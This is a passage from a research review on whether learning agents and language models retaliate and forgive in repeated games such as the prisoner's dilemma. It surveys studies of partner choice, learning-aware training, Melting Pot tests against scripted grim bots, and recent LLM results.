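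A forced-deviation test with only the last of these partners would make the strategy look grim about half the time. But the strategy defects because defecting earns a higher payoff, not as punishment, and it would stop defecting if the partner retaliated.

Harper and colleagues also trained some designs twice, once without errors and once with a 5% chance that each move would flip. The table covers a small neural network and a finite state machine, which is a strategy that switches between a fixed number of internal states. Scores are points per round. The last column gives the average number of matches won, out of 175, in a tournament with 5% errors.

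| Design | Errors in training | Score without errors | Score with errors | Matches won with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 2.91 | 2.41 | 138 |
| Neural network | 5% | 2.86 | 2.53 | 75 |
| Finite state machine | None | 2.95 | 2.38 | 103 |
| Finite state machine | 5% | 2.92 | 2.52 | 89 |

Training with errors lowered both designs' scores slightly in error-free matches and raised them by more in noisy ones. A player wins a match by defecting against a cooperating opponent more often than the opponent does the same to it. The strategies trained with errors scored more points but won fewer matches, as one would expect if they had learned to end retaliation sooner. This evidence is indirect, because Harper and colleagues did not measure how long the strategies retaliated.

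Grim trigger won about 156 matches in the noisy tournament but did not reach the top 15 by score. Spiteful tit-for-tat, a less severe strategy, came ninth. It copies the opponent's last move but defects permanently once the opponent defects twice in a row. Against this library, an agent could still do well with permanent punishment as long as a single error did not trigger it.

### Choosing whom to play

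An agent that can choose its partners can punish a defector by avoiding it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), 20 selfish Q-learning agents each choose a partner in every round, and the chosen agent cannot refuse. The two then play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent knows only the others' last moves, whoever they were playing against.

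With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose, they went through four phases.

1. At first the agents chose partners badly, so a good record brought no benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to find partners who had just cooperated, and they defected against them. The cooperators were exploited, but they also got to play more often.
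3. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to retaliate against partners whose last move was a defection. Exploitation became less profitable.
4. By about 15,000 episodes, most agents were playing tit-for-tat, and most games ended in mutual cooperation.

An avoided agent can always return in this experiment, because it still plays at least once a round with a partner it chooses, and one cooperative move clears its record. Agents also cannot learn grim trigger, since the only past move they see is their partner's last one. The experiment is good evidence that choice can lead selfish agents from defection to reciprocity, but it cannot show that choice favours forgiving reciprocity over grim reciprocity.

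Such a short record also makes a punisher look like an offender. When a tit-for-tat player with a bad record meets one with a good record, the first cooperates and the second defects, so they swap records. If everyone played tit-for-tat, the number of bad records would change only when an agent explored. An unconditional cooperator can stop a bad record from being passed on, because it cooperates with a player who has one and keeps its own record good. Anastassacos and colleagues found that other agents chose punishers less often, and that unconditional cooperators earned the most during the third phase. More exploration sped up the phases but led to less cooperation in the end. With too little exploration, the agents never reached the cooperative phase.

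### Whether agents take back a defector

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied avoidance between two agents. Each agent used one deep Q-network to choose whether to cooperate and another to choose whether to connect. The agents played only if both chose to connect. Otherwise both earned 0, the same as for mutual defection.

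When both agents learned from scratch, they ended up defecting no matter how often they could disconnect. When Ueshima and colleagues made one agent cooperate unconditionally, its partner exploited it unless the cooperator could disconnect in every round. With that option, cooperation dipped about halfway through training and then recovered.

By the end, the unconditional cooperators tried to connect 63% of the time after their partner cooperated and 40% of the time after it defected. If every agent followed these probabilities, a defector that always tried to reconnect would miss only about one and a half rounds on average. But these percentages are averages over 15 runs, and a trained Q-network usually makes the same choice in the same situation, so some agents may have always taken defectors back while others never did.

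When one agent played tit-for-tat, most pairs learned to cooperate even without the option to disconnect. The agents also tried to connect more than 80% of the time, whatever the other had done. A tit-for-tat player can protect itself by defecting, so it has little need to avoid its partner. In another condition, one agent always disconnected from defectors but was free to learn whether to cooperate. Both agents then learned to defect, so avoidance did not create cooperation, although it protected cooperation that already existed.

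Exclusion can last much longer without being a punishment. Baker also trained three agents in Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two. Agents could attack each other, and an agent that died came back after 100 steps. When the agents trained with uncertain shared rewards, the same agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed a lasting alliance against it because they gained by excluding someone, and it need not have done anything wrong.

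### Teaching a partner that is still learning

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent takes account of how its own behaviour changes what its co-player learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters φ₁ to increase its expected return J₁(φ₁, φ₂), treating the co-player's parameters φ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

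J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂), where Δφ₂ = α ∂J₂/∂φ₂.

The term Δφ₂ is the learning step the agent expects its co-player to take, and α is the size of that step. The step depends on φ₁, because what the co-player gains by changing depends on how the agent responds. The co-player learns to defect if the agent cooperates unconditionally, but it can learn to cooperate if the agent reciprocates, which makes reciprocity rewarding for the agent.

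Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that LOLA agents cooperated if they looked only a few learning steps ahead. If they looked 20 steps ahead, they planned for a co-player that had already adapted to them. Each then tried to exploit the other, so both earned little.

They also studied memory-one agents in a game that pays 2 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. When a learning-aware agent trained only with naive learners, which simply follow their own reward, it learned extortion. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the partner's best option but keeps the larger share of the gains. Meulemans and colleagues found that the learned policies closely fit a known formula for such strategies. In one example from that formula, the extorter earns twice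 as much as its partner:

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extortion, earning twice the partner's payoff | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This extorter is unfair but forgiving, since it punishes every defection but usually cooperates again once the partner does. Two such players with fixed strategies would eventually get stuck in mutual defection (DD), because neither cooperates after it. If they keep learning, however, each one's demands push the other to cooperate more, and in the experiments both learned to cooperate fully.

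Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learned to cooperate when they trained with both naive learners and each other, but defected when they trained only with each other. The second group defected because its training included no examples of how an agent's behaviour changes a naive learner.

A further calculation assumes that the agents in the mixed group all start as unconditional defectors. They then have an incentive to raise only one of their response probabilities, the chance of cooperating after DC, when the partner alone has cooperated. A naive learner that tries cooperation will learn to repeat it only if the agent rewards it. The response after DC is also the only entry in the table where tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ. A grim agent never rewards a partner for returning to cooperation in the same game, so it cannot teach that partner to return.

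The agents did not end up with exact tit-for-tat, even when Meulemans and colleagues started the mixed group from that strategy. They moved away from it because a slightly different policy taught naive learners faster. The final policies still cooperated fully with each other. The paper plots how the response probabilities changed but does not list their final values or test how the agents respond to a single forced defection.

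### Learning-aware agents with long memories

LOLA agents need access to their co-player's parameters, but COALA-PG, a method designed by Meulemans and colleagues, needs only the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, a COALA-PG agent plays 20 successive games of ten rounds with the same partner, remembers all of them, and learns to maximise its total reward across them. A naive partner updates its policy after each game, using 16 copies of the game played in parallel. One action can influence this update, which affects all 16 copies, so the method credits the action with a share of the later rewards from every copy.

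An agent with this much memory could keep punishing a partner until the last game for defecting in the first. That would be a mistake with a naive learner, whose early defections may only mean that it has not yet learned to cooperate. Agents trained only with naive learners instead guided them towards cooperation in the early games and exploited them in the later ones.

Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in a mixed group where three quarters of the partners were naive. The learning-aware agents cooperated with each other, although they were not told what kind of partner they had. They defected when the researchers removed the naive partners or used learning rules that gave too little weight to an action's effect on later games.

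COALA-PG also worked in CleanUp-lite, the small two-player version of Cleanup from the previous section. Agents from the mixed group earned more than agents trained with the other rules, divided the cleaning more equally and zapped each other less. In a separate experiment, agents trained only with naive partners got those partners to clean more often than the agents themselves did. The naive partners still earned more than naive partners paired with agents trained by other methods.

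We can't tell from the lower number of zaps how an agent would respond if its partner suddenly stopped cleaning. The agent might zap briefly, zap until the end of the episode, or stop cleaning too. These results come from five runs per method.

### Inferring a partner's strategy within one game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation can emerge without separate naive and learning-aware agents. The agents have recurrent networks that process the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They play half of their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with random probabilities, and must work out from the partner's moves which kind they are facing.

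To do well with so many strategies, an agent has to adapt during the game. It does this through in-context learning, which uses its memory of earlier rounds and leaves its parameters unchanged. Adapting this way also makes the agent vulnerable, because a partner can change its behaviour by influencing what it infers. The agent therefore acts as a naive learner within each game, while updates between games teach it to influence others.

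Weis and colleagues tested this explanation. They first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response during the game. They then froze it and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. When they trained two extorters together, both became more cooperative. But with a standard policy-gradient method called A2C, some pairs later fell back into defection.

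Agents trained with the full mixture of partners learned to cooperate with each other under both algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. Agents learned to defect if they trained only with other learning agents, or if they received their partner's strategy or type at the start of each game. Agents that knew their partner's type did not need to infer anything from its behaviour, much like agents with identical information in Baker's experiment.

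Partway through training, two agents typically began a game by trying to extort each other and then cooperated more as it went on. Early conflict did not lead to permanent defection, although these agents had enough memory to keep punishing each other for it. Most of the random strategies gave the agents little reason to cooperate, and they defected heavily once they identified a partner that did not play like tit-for-tat. A training group in which defection is often the best reply can therefore still produce agents that cooperate with each other.

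### Experiments that change only the partners

Several of these studies compare conditions that differ mainly in the agents' partners. The table also includes Kasberger and colleagues' comparison of fixed pairs with groups of ten, which the section on Q-learning describes.

| Study | What changed | Result of the change | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Adding earlier versions as partners | More stable reciprocity | None reported |
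| Anastassacos and colleagues | Chosen instead of random partners | Tit-for-tat instead of defection | Cooperators play more often |
| Ueshima and colleagues | A tit-for-tat partner instead of another learner | Cooperation instead of defection | One agent no longer learns whether to cooperate |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Removing naive learners | Defection instead of cooperation | None reported |
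| Weis and colleagues | Removing random fixed strategies | Defection instead of cooperation | For one of the two algorithms, the initial training data |
| Kasberger and colleagues | Groups of ten instead of fixed pairs | Grim trigger becomes the main cooperative strategy | Longer training |

There is fairly good evidence that agents do worse by holding a grudge when their partners change. In the mixed group that Meulemans and colleagues studied, the first response that unconditional defectors had reason to learn was to reward a partner's return to cooperation. The strategies that Harper and colleagues trained with errors also fit this pattern, although in that training the moves were unreliable and the mix of opponents stayed the same.

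It is less clear that exploiters make forgiving strategies do worse. Grim trigger emerged in Kasberger and colleagues' groups and in training against Harper and colleagues' library, both of which included partners who defected or could be exploited. But neither study varied the share of exploiters while keeping everything else the same.

A direct test would keep the algorithm, memory and game length fixed, and vary only the shares of three kinds of partner: tit-for-tat players who sometimes slip, permanent defectors, and exploiters who defect every other round. After training, every agent would face the same forced deviation. Based on the payoffs in the first table of this section, tit-for-tat should earn more than grim trigger unless the alternating exploiters outnumber the tit-for-tat partners who have slipped by more than three to one. Based on the same payoffs, generous tit-for-tat should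 earn more than grim trigger unless permanent defectors outnumber those partners by more than six to one.

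## Tests against scripted grim and forgiving partners

Training scores measure how well agents do with partners they have already adapted to. Melting Pot, a suite of games developed mainly at DeepMind, tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners, some of which are designed to be grim or forgiving.

### How the tests work

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced the Melting Pot suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. Each test has three steps.

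1. Researchers train a population of agents in one game, by any method they like. The published baseline agents trained for a billion steps.
2. The researchers switch learning off and place some of these agents, called focal agents, in the same game with bots they have never met. A focal agent with a memory can still adapt during an episode.
3. They average the rewards of the focal agents and leave out those of the bots.

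Some scenarios place one focal agent in a group of bots, while others add a few bots to a majority of focal agents. The designers built the more complex bots by training networks to carry out simple behaviours and writing rules for switching between those behaviours.

In the prisoner's dilemma games, players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, the mix of resources each carries determines their payoffs, based on the standard values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every player starts with one resource of each colour, so no one can fully cooperate or fully defect. Two players who have each picked up five green resources earn about 2.84 points each, and two who have each picked up five red ones earn about 1.41.

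### The bots and their rules

The table lists the main reciprocating bots in the second version of the suite. A "wrong" coin is a coin of the bot's colour that the focal agent takes.

| Game | Bot | When it stops cooperating | When it cooperates again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hair-trigger grim | After one defection | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two-strikes grim | After two defections | Never |
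| Prisoner's dilemma, eight players | Mixed grim | After one, two or three defections, depending on the bot | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players | Tit-for-tat | After one defection | Once the partner cooperates |
| Coins | Generous reciprocator | After three wrong coins within 150 steps | After 150 steps |
| Coins | Harsh reciprocator | After one wrong coin | After 100 steps |
| Cleanup | Reciprocator | When fewer than two others are cleaning | When two others clean |
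| Cleanup | Suspicious reciprocator | When fewer than three others are cleaning | When three others clean |

While punishing, the reciprocators in Coins take coins of either colour. Each also has a "strong" version that spends the first half of the punishment seeking out the other player's coins, even when this lowers its own reward.

None of the bots in Coins is grim, but an episode may last only 300 steps, so a 150-step punishment that starts late can continue until the end. An agent that took two wrong coins in every 150 steps would go unpunished by the generous bot and earn more than one that always cooperated, although Agapiou and colleagues describe full cooperation as the best response to this bot.

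The bots in Cleanup respond to how many others are cleaning, regardless of past defections, but cooperation can still be hard to restart. In one of Leibo and colleagues' original scenarios, two bots each clean only if at least two others do. Two focal agents have to start cleaning, and then one of them can stop. If the other stops too, both bots stop, and two focal agents have to clean again to restart them. A long breakdown in this game is therefore not evidence that any player is grim.

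### How the baseline agents scored

The first baselines used two general learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and a third, OPRE, which chooses among several learned behaviours in response to what other agents do. Each algorithm also had a prosocial version trained on the group's average reward. The table gives points per episode in the original eight-player prisoner's dilemma, where one focal agent visits seven bots.

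| Focal agent | With its training group | With unconditional cooperators | With two-strikes grim bots | With hair-trigger grim bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 7.1 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 32.9 |
| OPRE | 7.1 | 28.2 | 46.8 | 30.5 |
| V-MPO | 7.3 | 21.3 | 33.3 | 24.1 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 6.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
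| Agent trained with the bots themselves | – | 55.7 | 60.8 | 36.8 |

The selfish agents did badly with each other but earned roughly three to six times as much from grim bots as the prosocial agents did. A high score against grim bots is therefore not evidence that an agent avoided provoking them.

One likely reason is that each bot counts only the defections against itself, so a visitor can defect against several bots before they all retaliate. The selfish agents also scored about 40–60% more with two-strikes bots than with hair-trigger ones, as one would expect if they defected as often as each bot tolerated. The prosocial agents gained little or nothing from the extra tolerance. Cooperators may also have run short of green resources. Agapiou and colleagues note that this happens in their version of the game when many players collect them at once.

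For the second version, Agapiou and colleagues show scores in individual scenarios only as learning curves. On average, ACB, a revised A3C, did best, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. In Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents that moved at random. None of the agents learned to cooperate in Coins. Their scores there look high because the scale runs from the worst agent to the best, and random agents do so badly that even defectors score well.

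These baseline scores are now out of date. In 2021, V-MPO ranked first and A3C last. Agapiou and colleagues think ACB moved up mainly because they added a component that rescales rewards. They describe their results as a rough guide to how off-the-shelf methods perform without careful tuning.

### A language model that guesses its partner's strategy

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built around the language model GPT-4 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The model receives the rules and a text description of the map. After each encounter, it writes a hypothesis about the partner's strategy and predicts the partner's next move. Each hypothesis has a value that rises with correct predictions and falls with wrong ones. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value passes 0.7, which takes a new hypothesis four correct predictions in a row.

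Cross and colleagues compared this agent with OPRE and with agents trained by PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm described in the section on reciprocating agents. The table shows average reward per episode.

| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | OPRE | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 78.7 | 102.5 | 40.0 |
| Always defects | 21.9 | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| Hair-trigger grim | 31.6 | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Two-strikes grim | 27.8 | 38.1 | 16.5 |
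| Tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Tit-for-tat with occasional defections | 46.7 | 47.8 | 17.3 |
| Cooperates, then defects for good | 20.9 | 38.3 | 8.8 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat | 42.1 | 38.7 | 8.1 |

OPRE had the highest average over all ten scenarios, and Hypothetical Minds beat it in only two. But Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE scored higher because it collects resources more efficiently. Hypothetical Minds, which uses a language model, often walks across the map for resources it could have found nearby. It is fairer to compare each agent's score with what it earned against a permanent defector.

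Hypothetical Minds earned 2.4 times as much with a tit-for-tat partner as with a defector, while OPRE earned only 1.1 times as much. If players pick up five resources before each encounter and meet equally often, steady cooperation should earn about twice as much as steady defection. Hypothetical Minds therefore probably cooperated with the tit-for-tat partner for most of the episode.

With the hair-trigger grim partner, the ratios were 1.4 for Hypothetical Minds and 1.05 for OPRE. OPRE must have provoked this partner almost immediately. Hypothetical Minds seems to have provoked it in at least some of the five episodes. The Hypothetical Minds score varied unusually widely between episodes, so cooperation may have lasted in some and ended early in others.

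An agent cannot detect a grim partner by checking its predictions of the partner's moves, because those moves fit "always cooperates" and "tit-for-tat" equally well until the agent defects, after which a grim partner never cooperates again.

These results are also dated, since they come from a version of GPT-4 released in late 2023.

### The Melting Pot contest and later work

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, they used a statistical model to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities from its scores and each scenario's demands. The leading entries were more likely to score highly where cooperation was unnecessary, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner reportedly used hard-coded rules tailored to particular games.

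Tešić and colleagues conclude that at least one leading team may have exploited gaps in the evaluation. An overall Melting Pot score is therefore weak evidence that an agent reciprocates, and even weaker evidence that it forgives.

Some later work also changes the protocol. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), the learners train in Melting Pot games such as Cleanup and the prisoner's dilemma, with pre-trained agents as teammates. Scores from this setup are not directly comparable with the original baselines.

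### Why a grim bot cannot reveal a grim agent

A grim bot that defects permanently after a single defection tests whether an agent ever defects first. Tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation never do, so all four would earn the same score against this bot. The score doesn't measure how the agent would respond to a defection, because the bot never defects first.

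A grim agent could do well in much of the suite. Agapiou and colleagues recommend grim reciprocity as a reasonable strategy when the partner may be either a pure cooperator or a pure defector. They also recommend it, along with tit-for-tat, for a partner that cooperates for a while and then defects permanently.

The best evidence in these results that an agent can forgive comes from a bot that defects until the agent punishes it and then plays tit-for-tat. A grim agent would keep defecting against this bot and earn about as much as it does against a permanent defector. Hypothetical Minds earned nearly twice that, so it must have gone back to cooperating after punishing the bot.

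OPRE earned only 12% more with the same bot than with a permanent defector, but this low score is ambiguous because an agent that always defects would also score poorly. OPRE's higher score with noisy tit-for-tat is not a sign of forgiveness, because the noisy bot probably sometimes cooperated when it should have retaliated, which benefits even an unconditional defector.

One Cleanup scenario comes closer to testing for grim agents. Four bots alternate between eating and cleaning, starting with eating. Leibo and colleagues point out that a grim agent would treat this opening as a defection and retaliate, even though the bots start cleaning after 250 steps. All the baseline agents earned 14–32% less than when the bots cleaned first.

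However, this was probably not retaliation. An agent trained with these bots lost even more, 42%, so the order of eating and cleaning seems to affect how many apples are available. The selfish baselines also earned nothing when they played with each other, which suggests they had no habit of cleaning to give up.

### Reversing the test

To test whether an agent is itself grim, the experimenter must make the scripted partner defect. This reverses the forced-deviation test from the first section and resembles how Kasberger and colleagues classified Q-learning agents. In a game of 60 rounds, the test could work as follows.

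1. Train the agents as usual, then switch learning off.
2. Pair each agent with a partner that cooperates for 20 rounds, defects in round 21, and cooperates in every later round whatever the agent does.
3. Run a control game with the same agent and the same random seed, but without the defection.
4. Set aside agents that were not cooperating before round 21, and report how many there were.
5. Record how many of the others defect in round 22, how long they take to resume cooperation, and how many never do. Resuming could mean cooperating for five rounds in a row, so that one stray move does not count.

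The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80 of 100 separately trained agents cooperate in the first 20 rounds.

| Invented results for 80 agents | With the defection | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in round 22 | 60 (75%) | 4 (5%) | 70 points |
| Stop cooperating and never resume | 24 (30%) | 2 (2.5%) | 27.5 points |

The control matters because some agents would have defected in round 22 anyway. Suppose that, of the 36 agents that retaliate and later resume cooperating, 20 defect for one round, 10 for four rounds and 6 for twelve. The average is 3.7 rounds, but reporting only this figure would leave out the 24 agents that never resume cooperating.

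Even those 24 are not necessarily grim. A win-stay, lose-shift player would also keep defecting against this partner for the rest of the game, because it resumes cooperating only after a mutual defection. A second test, in which the partner defects twice in a row, separates the two strategies. The table shows how long each strategy defects in response.

| Agent's strategy | After one defection | After two in a row |
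|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Never defects | Never defects |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 round | 2 rounds |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Never defects | 1 round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Rest of the game | 1 round |
| Two-strikes grim | Never defects | Rest of the game |
| Grim trigger | Rest of the game | Rest of the game |

The second test also identifies two-strikes grim agents, which appear to cooperate unconditionally in the first. In the invented example, suppose 9 of the 24 agents resume cooperating after the double defection, while 5 of the 20 that had tolerated a single defection stop cooperating permanently. Then 15 agents behave like grim trigger and 5 like two-strikes grim, before any correction for the control.

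Some of these 20 agents may be exploiting a partner that never retaliates. In a third version, if the agent is still defecting after five rounds, the partner could defect for a few rounds and then cooperate again. An exploiter might return to cooperation once defecting stopped earning it higher rewards, but a grim agent would keep defecting.

The number of separately trained agents matters more than the number of games each one plays, because different training runs can produce different strategies. If 30% of runs produced grim agents, a study with three runs, as in Agapiou and colleagues' baselines, would have no grim agents about a third of the time.

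Melting Pot already builds bots by switching between behaviours, so the same method could produce these partners. In the prisoner's dilemma games, the bot would bring mostly red resources to one encounter and mostly green ones to the rest. In Cleanup, it would stop cleaning for perhaps 200 steps and then resume. The Cleanup control would need the same extra waste in the river while the bot kept cleaning, because agents may respond to the dirty water rather than to the partner's lapse.

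## Language models in repeated dilemmas

A language model can play a repeated dilemma without any training in the game. Each round, researchers prompt it with the rules and the moves so far and ask for its next move. The model's parameters don't change during play, so its response to a defection depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Other researchers train language models on the game's rewards, which is the only way to show how those rewards affect a model's play.

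### GPT-4 after a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the reversed test from the previous section. OpenAI's GPT-4 played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. The prompt called the moves F and J and stated the number of rounds. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the partner's defection.

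The result stayed the same when the researchers reordered the options, renamed them, or replaced points with dollars or coins. They then told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and cooperate from then on, and it defected in all ten rounds. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

GPT-4 may have defected to exploit its partner rather than out of a grudge, because this partner never retaliated. Later evidence shows that language models do exploit such partners. In one game from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played against an unconditional cooperator, and researchers estimated after each sentence of its reasoning which type of partner it had inferred. Once the estimate settled on "always cooperates", the model became much more likely to defect.

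One sentence about mistakes in the prompt was enough to restore cooperation, so "grim" describes GPT-4's behaviour under a particular prompt, not a fixed strategy. Hypothetical Minds, a different GPT-4 agent that Cross and colleagues tested, probably did return to cooperation after punishing a partner.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) similarly reports that GPT-4 players in five-round games seldom returned to cooperation after mutual defection, whether the prompt told them to be selfish or to care about fairness. Two players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly all the time, so they rarely had to recover from mutual defection. Other models of the period were more cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and the GPT-3.5 copies that Kasberger and colleagues tested cooperated in most rounds.

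### What newer models do

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The prompts used neutral labels and showed the full history of play. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The first-round and last-round figures come from ten-round games.

| Model | Overall | First round | Last round |
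|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 99–100 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | Below 3 | Below 3 |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 but never in round 10, when its partner could no longer retaliate. A test with a known last round may therefore mix a model's response to a defection with its response to the approaching end of the game.

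Behaviour also changed between generations of models. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 therefore does not reliably predict how its successors behave.

In one example from Affonso, the partner defected twice in a row after four rounds of mutual cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the next round, while GPT-5 Nano defected. Affonso defines a "forgiveness" rate as the chance of cooperating right after a partner's defection, which does not separate forgiveness from leniency.

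Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured the return to cooperation more directly. Copies of Google's Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds without knowing how long the game would last, and a program reversed 10% of their moves. Players prompted only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections. When the players could send each other messages, the rate rose to 22%, because a player could explain that a defection had been a mistake or say that it would cooperate next.

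The researchers call the silent players grim retaliators, but the players' moves best matched harsh versions of tit-for-tat, which do eventually forgive. One such strategy answers each defection with two. In one silent game, two players retaliated out of step, as two tit-for-tat players do, and had settled into permanent mutual defection by round 20.

Small choices in an experiment's design can also make a model look as if it holds a grudge. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection whenever it cannot read a model's answer after one retry. A model that began to format its answers badly would therefore appear to have stopped cooperating.

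### An imposed betrayal and an apology

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran a forced-deviation test with Google's Gemini Pro in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. The test used a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and each earns its output times the difference between 15 and total output. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1, the most they can earn when sharing profits equally. If each maximises its own profit, each produces 5 and earns 25.

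Both agents' outputs had reached 3.75 by round 5. In round 6, the researchers set one agent's output to 5.625, the most profitable one-round deviation, and the other agent raised its output to 5. In round 7, they cut the first agent's output to 2.5 as an apology, and the other returned to 3.75. It could have exploited the apology by producing 6.25, which would have earned it about 39.1 instead of 32.8.

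This is a clear example of retaliation followed by forgiveness, but it is only one example, and the apology was very generous. Yao and colleagues did not report what would have happened if the offender had only gone back to 3.75. They also list each response under the same round as the change that caused it, although the agents move simultaneously, so the exact delay is unclear.

The retaliation may also have come from the prompt. Yao and colleagues' sample prompt for cooperative play, written for their other game, instructs the agent to match a cooperative opponent and to punish an exploitative one in the next round. If the Cournot prompt was similar, an agent that retaliated was following its instructions.

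### Training on the rewards of the game

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. They called the moves A and B and never named the game. Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself for its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all cooperated some of the time at first. Despite their knowledge of reciprocity from text, all learned to defect, which is the usual result of selfish self-play.

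The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, a learning-aware method. An agent's advantage Aₜ measures how much better it did from round t onwards than in comparable games, and Bₜ is the same measure for its co-player. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to Aₜ, whereas Advantage Alignment uses

Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ,

where the sum covers the earlier rounds k, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done badly, the sum is negative, and the added term reinforces moves that hurt the co-player. If it has done well, the term reinforces moves that help the co-player. At γ = 0.9, the value Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, an event five rounds ago has 59% of its original weight. The method therefore builds in a preference for reciprocity in which old offences matter less, but training still determines the actual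 response.

Each agent played half of its training games against its current version and half against earlier versions. With the full method, agents earned an average of 2.96 points a round with each other. Without the added term, they earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection, even though they still played against earlier versions.

Piche and colleagues show what a trained agent did after a defection in three sample games:

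- In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected in round 3 and cooperated again in rounds 4 and 5, after its partner had resumed cooperating.
- In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, it answered a defection in round 2 by defecting in rounds 3 and 4, then returned to cooperation.
- In Trust-and-Split, where players exchange messages before dividing coins that one of them values more, it retaliated in round 7 and cooperated again in round 9.

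These responses are forgiving, but the researchers do not report how often the agents gave them. They also trained a new selfish learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split, and the learner came to cooperate. A grim agent might also have taught it to cooperate, because every game started afresh. Two of eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in constant defection, so the method was not fully reliable.

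*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one language model to influence how another learns, both to exploit it and to encourage cooperation. Success at this does not by itself show how long the first model punishes a defection.

Changing the reward is another way to produce cooperation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either tit-for-tat or another learning model. They renamed the moves and showed the model only the previous round. The rewards they compared lead to different responses to a defection:

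| Reward | What it favours after a partner's defection |
|---|---|
| The agent's own points | Whatever earns more against that partner |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperation, because with the standard payoffs it raises the total from 2 to 5 if the partner defects again |
| A penalty for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated | Neither move, because the penalty does not apply |

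Rewarding an agent for both players' combined points encourages unconditional cooperation rather than punishment followed by forgiveness. The penalty can encourage a return to cooperation, because it applies again as soon as the partner cooperates. Tennant and colleagues also combined the penalty with the agent's own points. They measured responses to the partner's last move, but the response to a first defection cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both defect.

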